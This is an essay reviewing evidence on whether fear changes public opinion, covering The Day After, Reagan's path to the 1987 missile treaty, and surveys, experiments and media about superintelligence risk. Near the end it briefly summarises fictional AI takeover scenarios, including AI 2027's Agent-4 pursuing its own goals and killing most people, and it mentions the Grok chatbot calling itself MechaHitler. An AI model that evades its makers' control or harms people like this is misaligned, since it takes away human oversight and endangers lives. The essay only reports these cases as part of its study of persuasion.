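Few viewers called the hotlines. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and they were mostly in support of the film. Overpeck found that newspapers led with upset viewers even when just as many of the people they had interviewed were calm.

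Researchers knew about the broadcast in advance and prepared to study it. Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed dozens of their studies for an Institute of Medicine symposium. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more often and were more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival if one happened. The extra thinking faded within several weeks. Fourteen of the papers she cites tested whether the film changed what people wanted their government to do about nuclear weapons, and none found a change.

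Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, give a more hopeful account from one of the better designs. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards, so they could compare viewers with people who had not watched. Respondents said they were more likely to take part in antinuclear activities than before, and the rise was clearest among those who had seen the film. But they also felt less able to do anything useful about the danger and had less wish to survive a nuclear war. (Fiske's review reports essentially no effect on efficacy, so the drop may not be general.)

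Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the publicity had an effect of its own. The studies also lack a clean comparison group, because almost everyone in America heard about the film that month. If the publicity affected both viewers and non-viewers, the difference between them understates the combined effect of the film and its publicity. That difference would overstate the film's effect on other people if those who already worried about nuclear war were more likely to watch and were more strongly affected by it.

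Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report nationwide random telephone surveys made on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on armaments hardly changed, but support for President Reagan rose, as support for a president often does in a crisis. Neither side had predicted this result, though the White House had hoped for something like it. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over". The plan was for his secretary of state, George Shultz, to go on ABC straight after the film and say that it showed why existing policy was right. Shultz did so, but the surveys can't separate his effect from the film's.

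Fiske argues that when an issue is on people's minds, they become more extreme in whatever direction they already leaned, which would explain most of these results. Freeze supporters who see burning cities want a freeze, while people who trust in a strong arsenal want a stronger one. Overpeck describes a television programme that interviewed two politically active families, one from each camp, about the film. Both came away more convinced of their existing views.

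The film also had little room to increase support for a freeze, since 77% of Americans already wanted one if the Soviet Union would join. About 70% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. These people had accepted the campaigners' main claims, but most of them did nothing. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who understood that she had a one-in-three chance of dying and went on with her normal life. The people who did act thought about nuclear war often, pictured it concretely and believed that citizens could help prevent it.

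The kind of fear also matters. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) draws on a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Seniors who often worried about nuclear war tended to be interested in politics and willing to take part. Those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated tended to withdraw from politics. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a campaigner who tries to make people worry can't assume that they will also despair, or that they won't. Powell also notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, a year before the film.

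Some activists had come to similar conclusions from their own audiences. In the early 1980s Helen Caldicott and other doctors went from town to town describing what a single warhead would do to the place where their listeners were sitting, in a talk insiders called the "bombing run". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), the head of Caldicott's organisation decided the talk's time had passed when a listener interrupted to say they knew all that and wanted to know what they could do. The article argues that the freeze campaign attracted millions of people in 1982 because it gave them credible hope, and that many drifted away once the freeze looked unlikely. The argument comes from people who wanted to improve the movement, and they admit that nobody had tested fear appeals on audiences already numb with terror.

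### Reagan's education in 1983

The audience studies don't cover Reagan, the viewer who mattered most. He watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he took it as support for the policy he already held, writing that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

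In June 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that controls American nuclear missiles, and the computer, unable to tell a game from the real thing, nearly starts a war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

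Fifteen months after the question, in September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that set the first national policy on the security of government computers. This is among the clearest cases of a film leading to government action, though other conditions helped. Willis Ware, a computer scientist whom the film-makers had consulted, had been warning about insecure networks since the 1960s, so experts inside the government already knew the answer to Reagan's question. Reagan had also put a specific question to someone who had to reply, and officials could act on the answer without waiting for the Soviet Union.

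It is less clear whether the directive was sensible. It gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting computers well outside the military. Congress thought this went too far and in 1987 handed responsibility for most civilian government systems to another agency. The directive also addressed hacking, which Reagan's officials knew how to deal with, rather than the film's most frightening idea, that a machine might be left in charge of the missiles.

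In the month Reagan saw *WarGames*, the Pentagon held Proud Prophet, a war game in which the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and Vessey secretly took part. The players used real war plans to test ideas for fighting a limited nuclear war. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, who gives the fullest account of the game in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the limited strikes escalated to an all-out exchange that killed half a billion people at once and at least as many again afterwards. He says the government then dropped several of the ideas the players had tried and much of the loose talk about winning. If so, this is a strong result for a simulation, because the players could change the plans themselves. But the evidence rests heavily on one account, written almost thirty years later, and Reagan did not play.

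Then, in November, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised asking for and giving permission to use nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officers seem to have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and nuclear-capable Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Overpeck repeats the common view that the Soviets nearly mistook it for a first strike. American intelligence reviewers took the danger seriously in 1990, but historians who have worked in Soviet-bloc archives, such as Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. Either way, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow was afraid, and his reports eventually reached Reagan.

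Reagan knew he had no intention of attacking anyone, so he found it hard to believe that many people at the top of the Soviet system were genuinely afraid of America. In his memoirs he called their fear surprising. Learning of it could affect a president differently from watching *The Day After*. A president who is only afraid of nuclear war may build more weapons to deter it, as Reagan meant to do after seeing the film. If he also learns that his opponent is afraid of him, he has reason to wonder whether more weapons will make an attack more likely.

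Reagan may not have learned this from Able Archer. In his diary on 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, he described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them, but he had probably not yet seen Gordievsky's reports. The same entry mentions a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he had asked for two years earlier. He later wrote that the events in the briefing resembled those in the ABC film, and that people at the Pentagon who still thought such a war winnable were crazy.

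### Did these experiences lead to the 1987 treaty?

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first agreement to abolish a class of nuclear weapons, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Some people give *The Day After* part of the credit. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After, rethinking war and nuclear weapons* (2023) interviews David Craig, a television producer and academic whose book on the film is subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*. Meyer dismissed as a myth the story that Reagan had sent him a telegram saying his film had played a part.

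The political scientist Beth Fischer made the most careful case in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She starts from the timing. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983, but on 16 January 1984 he gave a speech about shared interests and the danger of misunderstanding. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he can't have caused the change. The film, the briefing and Able Archer all came in the three months before the speech, and Reagan's writings confirm that at least the film and the briefing affected him.

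But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades. In December 1945, at the height of the scientists' campaign, he agreed to appear at an antinuclear rally in Hollywood, but his film studio objected. In November 1981 he proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in Europe, on terms close to those of the final treaty. In April 1982 he said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He therefore already held these aims before he saw the film. The experiences of 1983 could still have made him more impatient to talk to the Soviets, which is a weaker claim than Fischer's but more plausible.

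Reagan's conduct immediately afterwards doesn't suggest that the film changed his mind. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Defenders of the missiles would answer that deploying them brought Moscow back to the talks, and Reagan believed this. In that case his fear and his arms build-up served the same policy, so the build-up isn't evidence that he was unmoved. But that also makes it very hard to say what he would have done differently if he had never seen the film.

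The January speech produced no agreement. Gorbachev's concessions later led to one. He accepted that the Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases and, in February 1987, stopped insisting that Reagan limit his missile defence programme first. The poor state of the Soviet economy gave him a reason to want a calmer world, but it does not fully explain the change, since his predecessors had refused under the same economic conditions and missiles of this type were a small part of the military budget. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 may also have frightened him. He later wrote that it had made the effects of a nuclear bomb much easier to imagine. Nobody had to persuade him that such a disaster was possible, because it had happened in his own country.

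The protest movement partly supports the theory, though it is usually listed as a rival explanation, because its members were frightened people acting on their fear. Hundreds of thousands marched in New York in June 1982, and in polls that year as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze. Crowds in Western Europe were even larger. Reagan's advisers put forward the 1981 proposal partly to answer these protests, and some expected Moscow to refuse it. The protesters never got their freeze, but they helped make it politically risky for a president running for re-election in 1984 to seem uninterested in peace, which is another possible reason for the January speech.

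Reagan is a single case, and half a dozen influences reached him within a few months, so nobody can isolate the effect of each. The treaty would probably still have happened without *The Day After*, but probably not without Gorbachev, at least not in 1987. The case that fear helped is stronger if it includes the marches, the briefing and Chernobyl than if it rests on the film alone.

### What made nuclear fear usable

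People who feared nuclear weapons after August 1945 feared something that had already happened. The bombs had destroyed two cities, and there were photographs and survivors to show the results. Morrison only had to imagine the same destruction in Manhattan, and Meyer in Kansas. Someone trying to convey the danger of superintelligence has no comparable event to draw on, so the audience has to accept an argument before a depiction of the danger means anything to them.

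Visible damage was not enough in 1946, when Hiroshima was still in ruins and the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed anyway. The main difference by 1987 was that the United States and the Soviet Union had a practical way to limit their weapons. They had signed several arms treaties, and each knew roughly what the other had because satellites could photograph missile bases. They could agree on a limit, destroy missiles in front of witnesses and check again the following year. Governments have much less practice at limiting AI. Inspectors could in principle find and count large collections of AI chips, but no treaty has yet tested this, and software is much easier to hide than a missile.

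Nuclear leaders could also keep the weapon while refusing to use it, and their caution usually took this form. If campaigners against superintelligence are right that the dangerous step is building it, a leader who builds one and then shows Truman's kind of restraint may already be too late. His example is more encouraging to someone who thinks people could keep control of a superintelligence.

The treaty also removed only about 4% of the two countries' warheads, and each could still have destroyed the other several times over. If Moscow had hidden a few dozen missiles, American security would have been much the same. A hidden project to build superintelligence could matter far more, so before agreeing to stop its own work, a government would want much better proof that its rivals had stopped.

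## Do arguments about superintelligence change what the public thinks?

In 1983 most Americans already expected to die in a nuclear war, so *The Day After* had little to persuade them of. Opinions about superintelligence are probably less settled. Arguments raise people's estimates of the danger, usually by a small amount. But researchers have mostly measured the rise within minutes of presenting the argument, and they know far less about whether it lasts or leads anyone to act.

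### What a short argument does

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected arguments for AI risk on the website of AI Impacts, a research group. To see whether the public would also be unconvinced by the arguments they found weakest, they surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the likelihood again.

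In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average estimate of 24% (the median was 11%). If 500 people answered, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs. Even if the arguments had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 15.

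One of the eleven texts was a dummy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did poorly at raising participants' estimates of the danger, yet they rated it the third most compelling. They may have just agreed that AI will make a lot of music. A campaigner who asks a test audience whether an argument is compelling will therefore learn little about whether it changes their view of the danger.

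The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools. Arguments about AI as a new and competing kind of agent were less effective, and the argument from expert opinion was the least effective. That may be because it implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, which would give someone who had just said 24% a good reason to lower their estimate. Campaigners who quote the researchers' average of 15% could have the same problem with people whose own estimates are higher.

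In the first round, with 40 people, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The comparison is loose because they didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, but it suggests that any study presenting only one side may not predict how people would respond in a real debate, where somebody will supply the other side.

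The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Young guesses that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look acceptable. The choice of buttons may have affected the estimates more than the arguments did.

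Grace and Young call the survey "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. Some answers are hard to take seriously as estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study that seems to show a far larger effect. He gave 100 Americans one of four readings, which took about three minutes on average. Twenty were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. One reading listed experts' worries, and another explained how AI can pursue its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, and the last told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks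 from AI, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

Differences in the questions could explain most of the gap between Wilson's 79% and Grace and Young's 20%. Wilson asked people once, after the reading, whether it had changed them. Grace and Young asked for the same number before and after the reading and calculated the change. Someone whose answer stayed at 10% could honestly tell Wilson that she was more concerned because the reading had made her think, or she could say so as a favour to a friend. Nobody in Wilson's study read about an unrelated topic, such as music, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after doing that.

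Wilson also concludes that the readings had a moderate effect on concern, citing an effect size of 0.23. That statistic (Cohen's f) measures how much the results differed between the four readings, not how far any of them changed people's minds. Differences that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The story about losing control had the highest average and the passage on literal goals the lowest, a difference that would be worth testing on a larger sample.

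### A longer read and an evening at Harvard

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The packet was a side test in a randomised study of 815 people that mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. It made little or no difference whether a text referred to how the models "think" or to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers added the packet because a single reading session might be too little to change opinions at all, and they wanted to check that it could.

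Arguments about superintelligence could change public opinion. Readers thought worse of AI's effect on society afterward, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that their answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. But a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, and even a tiny change can produce a large Bayes factor in a large sample. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). Their views on who is to blame for AI's mistakes and on whether AI will replace workers changed little or not at all. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

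That last result is odd, since most warnings about superintelligence are about losing control. The study may have been too small to detect a change. The questions on control and on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so an easier or harder second set could hide a change or create a false one. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is the most trustworthy of the three. But people can decide that AI is bad for society without thinking about superintelligence, just as the legislator who watches an AI break into a computer can start worrying about hackers without thinking about it.

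*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a fuller version of the argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist who teaches there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections, for example that language models might understand human goals better because they learn from human writing.

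Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming the companies building it went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys and had responses that could be matched. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

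The mean gives a better idea of the size of the change. When answers come in wide bands, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole band. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and six went down. The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
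|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more attendee had heard nothing at all. The four groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. The obvious explanation is that the talk was new to them but familiar to the experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have got more out of the objections. But the fall among experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the argument might have rated their familiarity lower.

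The event had no control group, but little else, such as news, could have changed people's minds in an hour. The demand effect (people giving the answers they think the organizers want) is a bigger problem, and the survey's anonymity only reduces it. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average rise for the whole audience was smaller than the measured rise.

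Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the paper, and his co-author interviewed him. Multiple-choice answers leave little room for bias in the counting, but they chose the questions, and the result would be more convincing if it came from an independent team.

The audience was also unusually concerned about AI before Soares spoke. 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The figure rose to 96% afterward, which was nearly as high as it could go. People who choose to spend an evening on the book may be more open to its argument than most, or may have fewer doubts left to remove.

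Even so, the result is probably more than noise. In the AI Impacts survey, about a third of people changed their estimates, but similar numbers raised and lowered them. At Harvard, nearly five people raised their estimates for each one who lowered theirs, despite the objections. One difference is that Soares was there to answer the objections, while participants in Grace and Young's first round had nobody to answer theirs. If that explains the different results, campaigners have more reason to turn up in person than to send a document.

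### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Agar and Vilaça feared that worry about superintelligence would take concern away from other problems that need it. Some critics of AI companies complain more narrowly that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British.

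Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not style. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

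People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is common on such scales, these effects are a little over 0.2 SD. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

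The experiments found no consistent sign that existential headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the first, the headlines made people rate AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict, but that result was borderline after correction. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the other direction that could easily be chance. In that experiment, all the groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

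In a university press release that ran in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, Gilardi says public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" His experiments support this for people's opinions, but survey respondents can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. The critics are partly complaining about news coverage and politicians' time, where giving more to one subject usually means giving less to another. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test that trade-off, so the idea of a fixed pool may still describe parliamentary time well even if it describes worry poorly.

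### Jobs, children and extinction

When people have to choose between messages, they rank extinction as the least persuasive theme. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least persuasive of four messages each time.

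Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed closely by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

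The researchers offer three psychological explanations. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world, so they avoid or dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a rapid takeoff in AI feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage less with information they can't connect to their own lives, such as warnings about an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

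The third explanation fits the results best. People can easily picture losing a job, and parents can easily picture a chatbot harming their child. This explanation also agrees with the finding that fear appeals work better when they stress the reader's own risk. The growth explanation could account for doubts about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but a message can say that AI might kill everyone without mentioning speed. The explanation about avoiding death fits less well because participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments who read about catastrophe moved towards believing in it, though they may still have preferred not to think about it afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed all three ideas from other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply here.

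They also list *The Day After* among the films that mobilised the public, which is hard to reconcile with the 14 papers in Fiske's review that found no change in what people wanted their government to do. They are more convincing when they argue that nuclear war was easier to relate to because millions of people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed anyone. If extinction messages would move 30% of people to act and jobs messages 40%, extinction would still come last. People are also poor at predicting what they will do, and saying that you would contact a representative takes no effort. Each theme had only three messages, so one could skew the average. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health, while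 the other two were about neutral. Better-written messages about extinction might have done better, though they would have had a large gap to close.

Arguments about jobs may also be less useful than the ranking implies. People in the researchers' focus groups cared a lot about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

A separate experiment helps explain the appeal of children and jobs. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim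 raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is another example of the psychic numbing Slovic described.

Superintelligence is hard to fit to this method because it has no victims yet. But the most compelling story in the experiment was set in the future and was about one invented victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. So a vivid story can be fictional as long as it is about someone. A campaigner who writes one has to choose a particular disaster, which readers may find easier to dismiss than a general warning.

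Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help with more dangerous systems. They accept that it could lead only to an age limit on chatbots. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on a later set of focus groups, recommends combining the two approaches by starting with current problems and ending with future catastrophe.

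Whether this counts as success depends on what the campaigner wants. A campaign to make companies test their models can succeed even if the public has never thought about superintelligence. But ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and voters who are angry about job losses have no particular reason to support that and might be just as happy with better unemployment benefits.

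### Why the studies seem to disagree

People can believe in a danger without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a summer 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

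That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and also made AI a top issue. About 7% of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity put it in their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or zero.

These people can't all have meant their answer seriously enough to act on it. Some probably gave a quick answer to a strange question. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do about it, or expect it to happen long after the next election. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups, but it suggests that raising the 27% to 35% wouldn't by itself make AI an election issue.

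The experiments look less contradictory because they measured different things. At Harvard and in the AI Impacts survey, people estimated a probability. Hoes and Gilardi's clearest result was about what AI can do. Wilson asked about concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to pick the message most likely to make them act. A voter might read an article about superintelligence, raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 30% and say she is more concerned, but still choose the message about jobs because her son has just been laid off. Her answers would be consistent, but she would count as a success at Harvard, in the AI Impacts survey and in Wilson's pilot, and as evidence against extinction messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

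The studies also differed in how much argument they presented and to whom. A paid survey taker who reads a paragraph between two other surveys has less reason to think hard than someone who travels across Boston in the evening to hear Soares. That may be why the average rise at Harvard was about five times the rise in the AI Impacts survey. But the ratio doesn't mean much, because the range of possible answers, the wording of the questions and the people all differed.

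Together, the studies give reasonable evidence that arguments change belief a little, and weaker evidence that arguments about everyday harms are better at getting people to act. None of the studies set out to measure felt understanding. The closest thing they measured was concern, and someone can report more concern without grasping the danger as real.

### How long it lasts and what people do

None of these studies reports a follow-up survey a week or a month later, and there is some reason to doubt that the effects last. The film *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war more often, but this effect faded within several weeks.

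The rise at Harvard could fade in the same way. It could also last longer, because people new to superintelligence may have no earlier opinion to return to, and frequent news about AI reminds them of the issue. But that news will also include many people saying that the danger is exaggerated.

Persuasion can change behaviour as well as opinions, at least on subjects other than superintelligence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. An immediate effect may be enough for a campaigner who wants signatures or donations and asks for them right away, but someone who needs voters to remember superintelligence at the next election also needs the effect to last.

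No comparable result exists for arguments about AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't report the results in the main text of their article. Wilson's participants said they were more supportive of regulation, and Trippenbach's said which messages would make them act. Nobody in either study had to write to a representative.

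## What have books, films and online scenarios achieved?

Since April 2025, an online story, a book, a documentary and several YouTube videos have presented the case about superintelligence to far larger audiences than any researcher could recruit for a study. Their makers know roughly how many people clicked or watched, but hardly anyone has checked what those people believed or did afterwards. The best evidence that such works change behaviour comes from a film about climate change.

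### A story with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to build better ones, until a system named Agent-4 surpasses its makers and has its own goals. Readers choose between two endings. In one ending, the people in charge catch Agent-4 in time. In the other, they keep racing, and the AI kills most people within hours and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

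When Carlsmith tried to picture an AI catastrophe, he got no further than whirling knives. *AI 2027* describes one for its readers, with names, dates and a chain of decisions. To write it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people.

Someone who reads "AI 2027" as a forecast will expect superintelligence sooner than its authors did, and may dismiss the danger if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. The story follows roughly the single most likely course of events, and a footnote explains that the authors' median date for AGI was somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the story, later gave part of the reason for this gap in a post on the reactions to it. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest would each slow AI down, and each has a 30% chance of happening, none is likely enough to go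 into the story. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Its readers eventually included JD Vance, the American vice-president.

The authors asked very little of this audience. They invited sceptics to bet against them or write rival scenarios, and were only starting to think about policy recommendations. By that standard they did well. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and Steve Newman argued that a single bottleneck in AI research would spoil the predicted speed-up. But people who will argue about research bottlenecks were probably paying attention to AI already, and visitor counts can't show how the scenario affected everyone else.

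### A book with its conclusion in the title

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that would leave people alive, tell a story about a fictional AI named Sable, and call for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. This request is much more specific than anything in *AI 2027*, but few readers have the power to carry it out.

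The book made the New York Times bestseller list and was praised by people with no history in AI safety, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, also endorsed it. He was sceptical that AI development would end in extinction, but he wrote that its proposals deserved serious consideration, perhaps because he thought his scepticism might be "a failure of imagination".

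The closest thing to a measured effect is the rise in risk estimates at Harvard, which followed a talk about the book. Reading the three hundred pages might have a larger effect than an hour's talk, or a smaller one, since readers can't raise their objections with Soares.

### A documentary for people who know nothing about AI

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and in the film he asks experts whether this is a terrible time to have a child. He told the Associated Press that he stands in for any "regular person" trying to understand what is going on. More than 40 people answer his questions, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another interviewee, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, says he knows people working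 on AI risk who don't expect their children to make it to high school.

This is a sensible way to make an abstract danger feel close. Messages about children and stories about one person both did well in Trippenbach and Ward's tests. Roher does not press a single conclusion, though, and says he became an "apocaloptimist" because he expects AI to bring both great good and great harm.

The film reached Netflix by 15 September 2026. Center for Humane Technology claimed in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it. That is the number of people with a subscription, most of whom will not watch the film. It could still reach a very large audience, since *The Social Dilemma*, an earlier Netflix documentary with Harris, reached 100 million people, according to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates.

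The Center for Humane Technology asks viewers to share the film with five people and host a screening. Its page for people wondering "what now?" also offers a discussion guide, a campaign to join and seven principles for AI. The principles cover product testing, legal liability, jobs, privacy and chatbots that pretend to be human. Only the one on international limits comes close to addressing superintelligence, and its text is about surveillance, manipulation and instability. Viewers who join the campaign because the film made them fear extinction may find that it is mostly about other issues.

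Shapira raised a related worry when he interviewed Harris and Ted Tremper, one of the film's producers. He said many people hear the warning and agree with it, then decide that it's a crazy world and let their concern fade. Roher was still concerned in October 2026, when he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. But he had spent about three years making the film, so his reaction may not be typical of people who spend an evening watching it.

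### What a minute of video costs

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has published detailed figures for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first long video, in July 2025, retold *AI 2027* with a presenter, film-quality lighting and physical props. The second was about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had started calling itself MechaHitler. In early 2026 the team adapted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acting out the story of Sable and adding interviews with a congressman and a former White House adviser. By then, according to 80,000 Hours, the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

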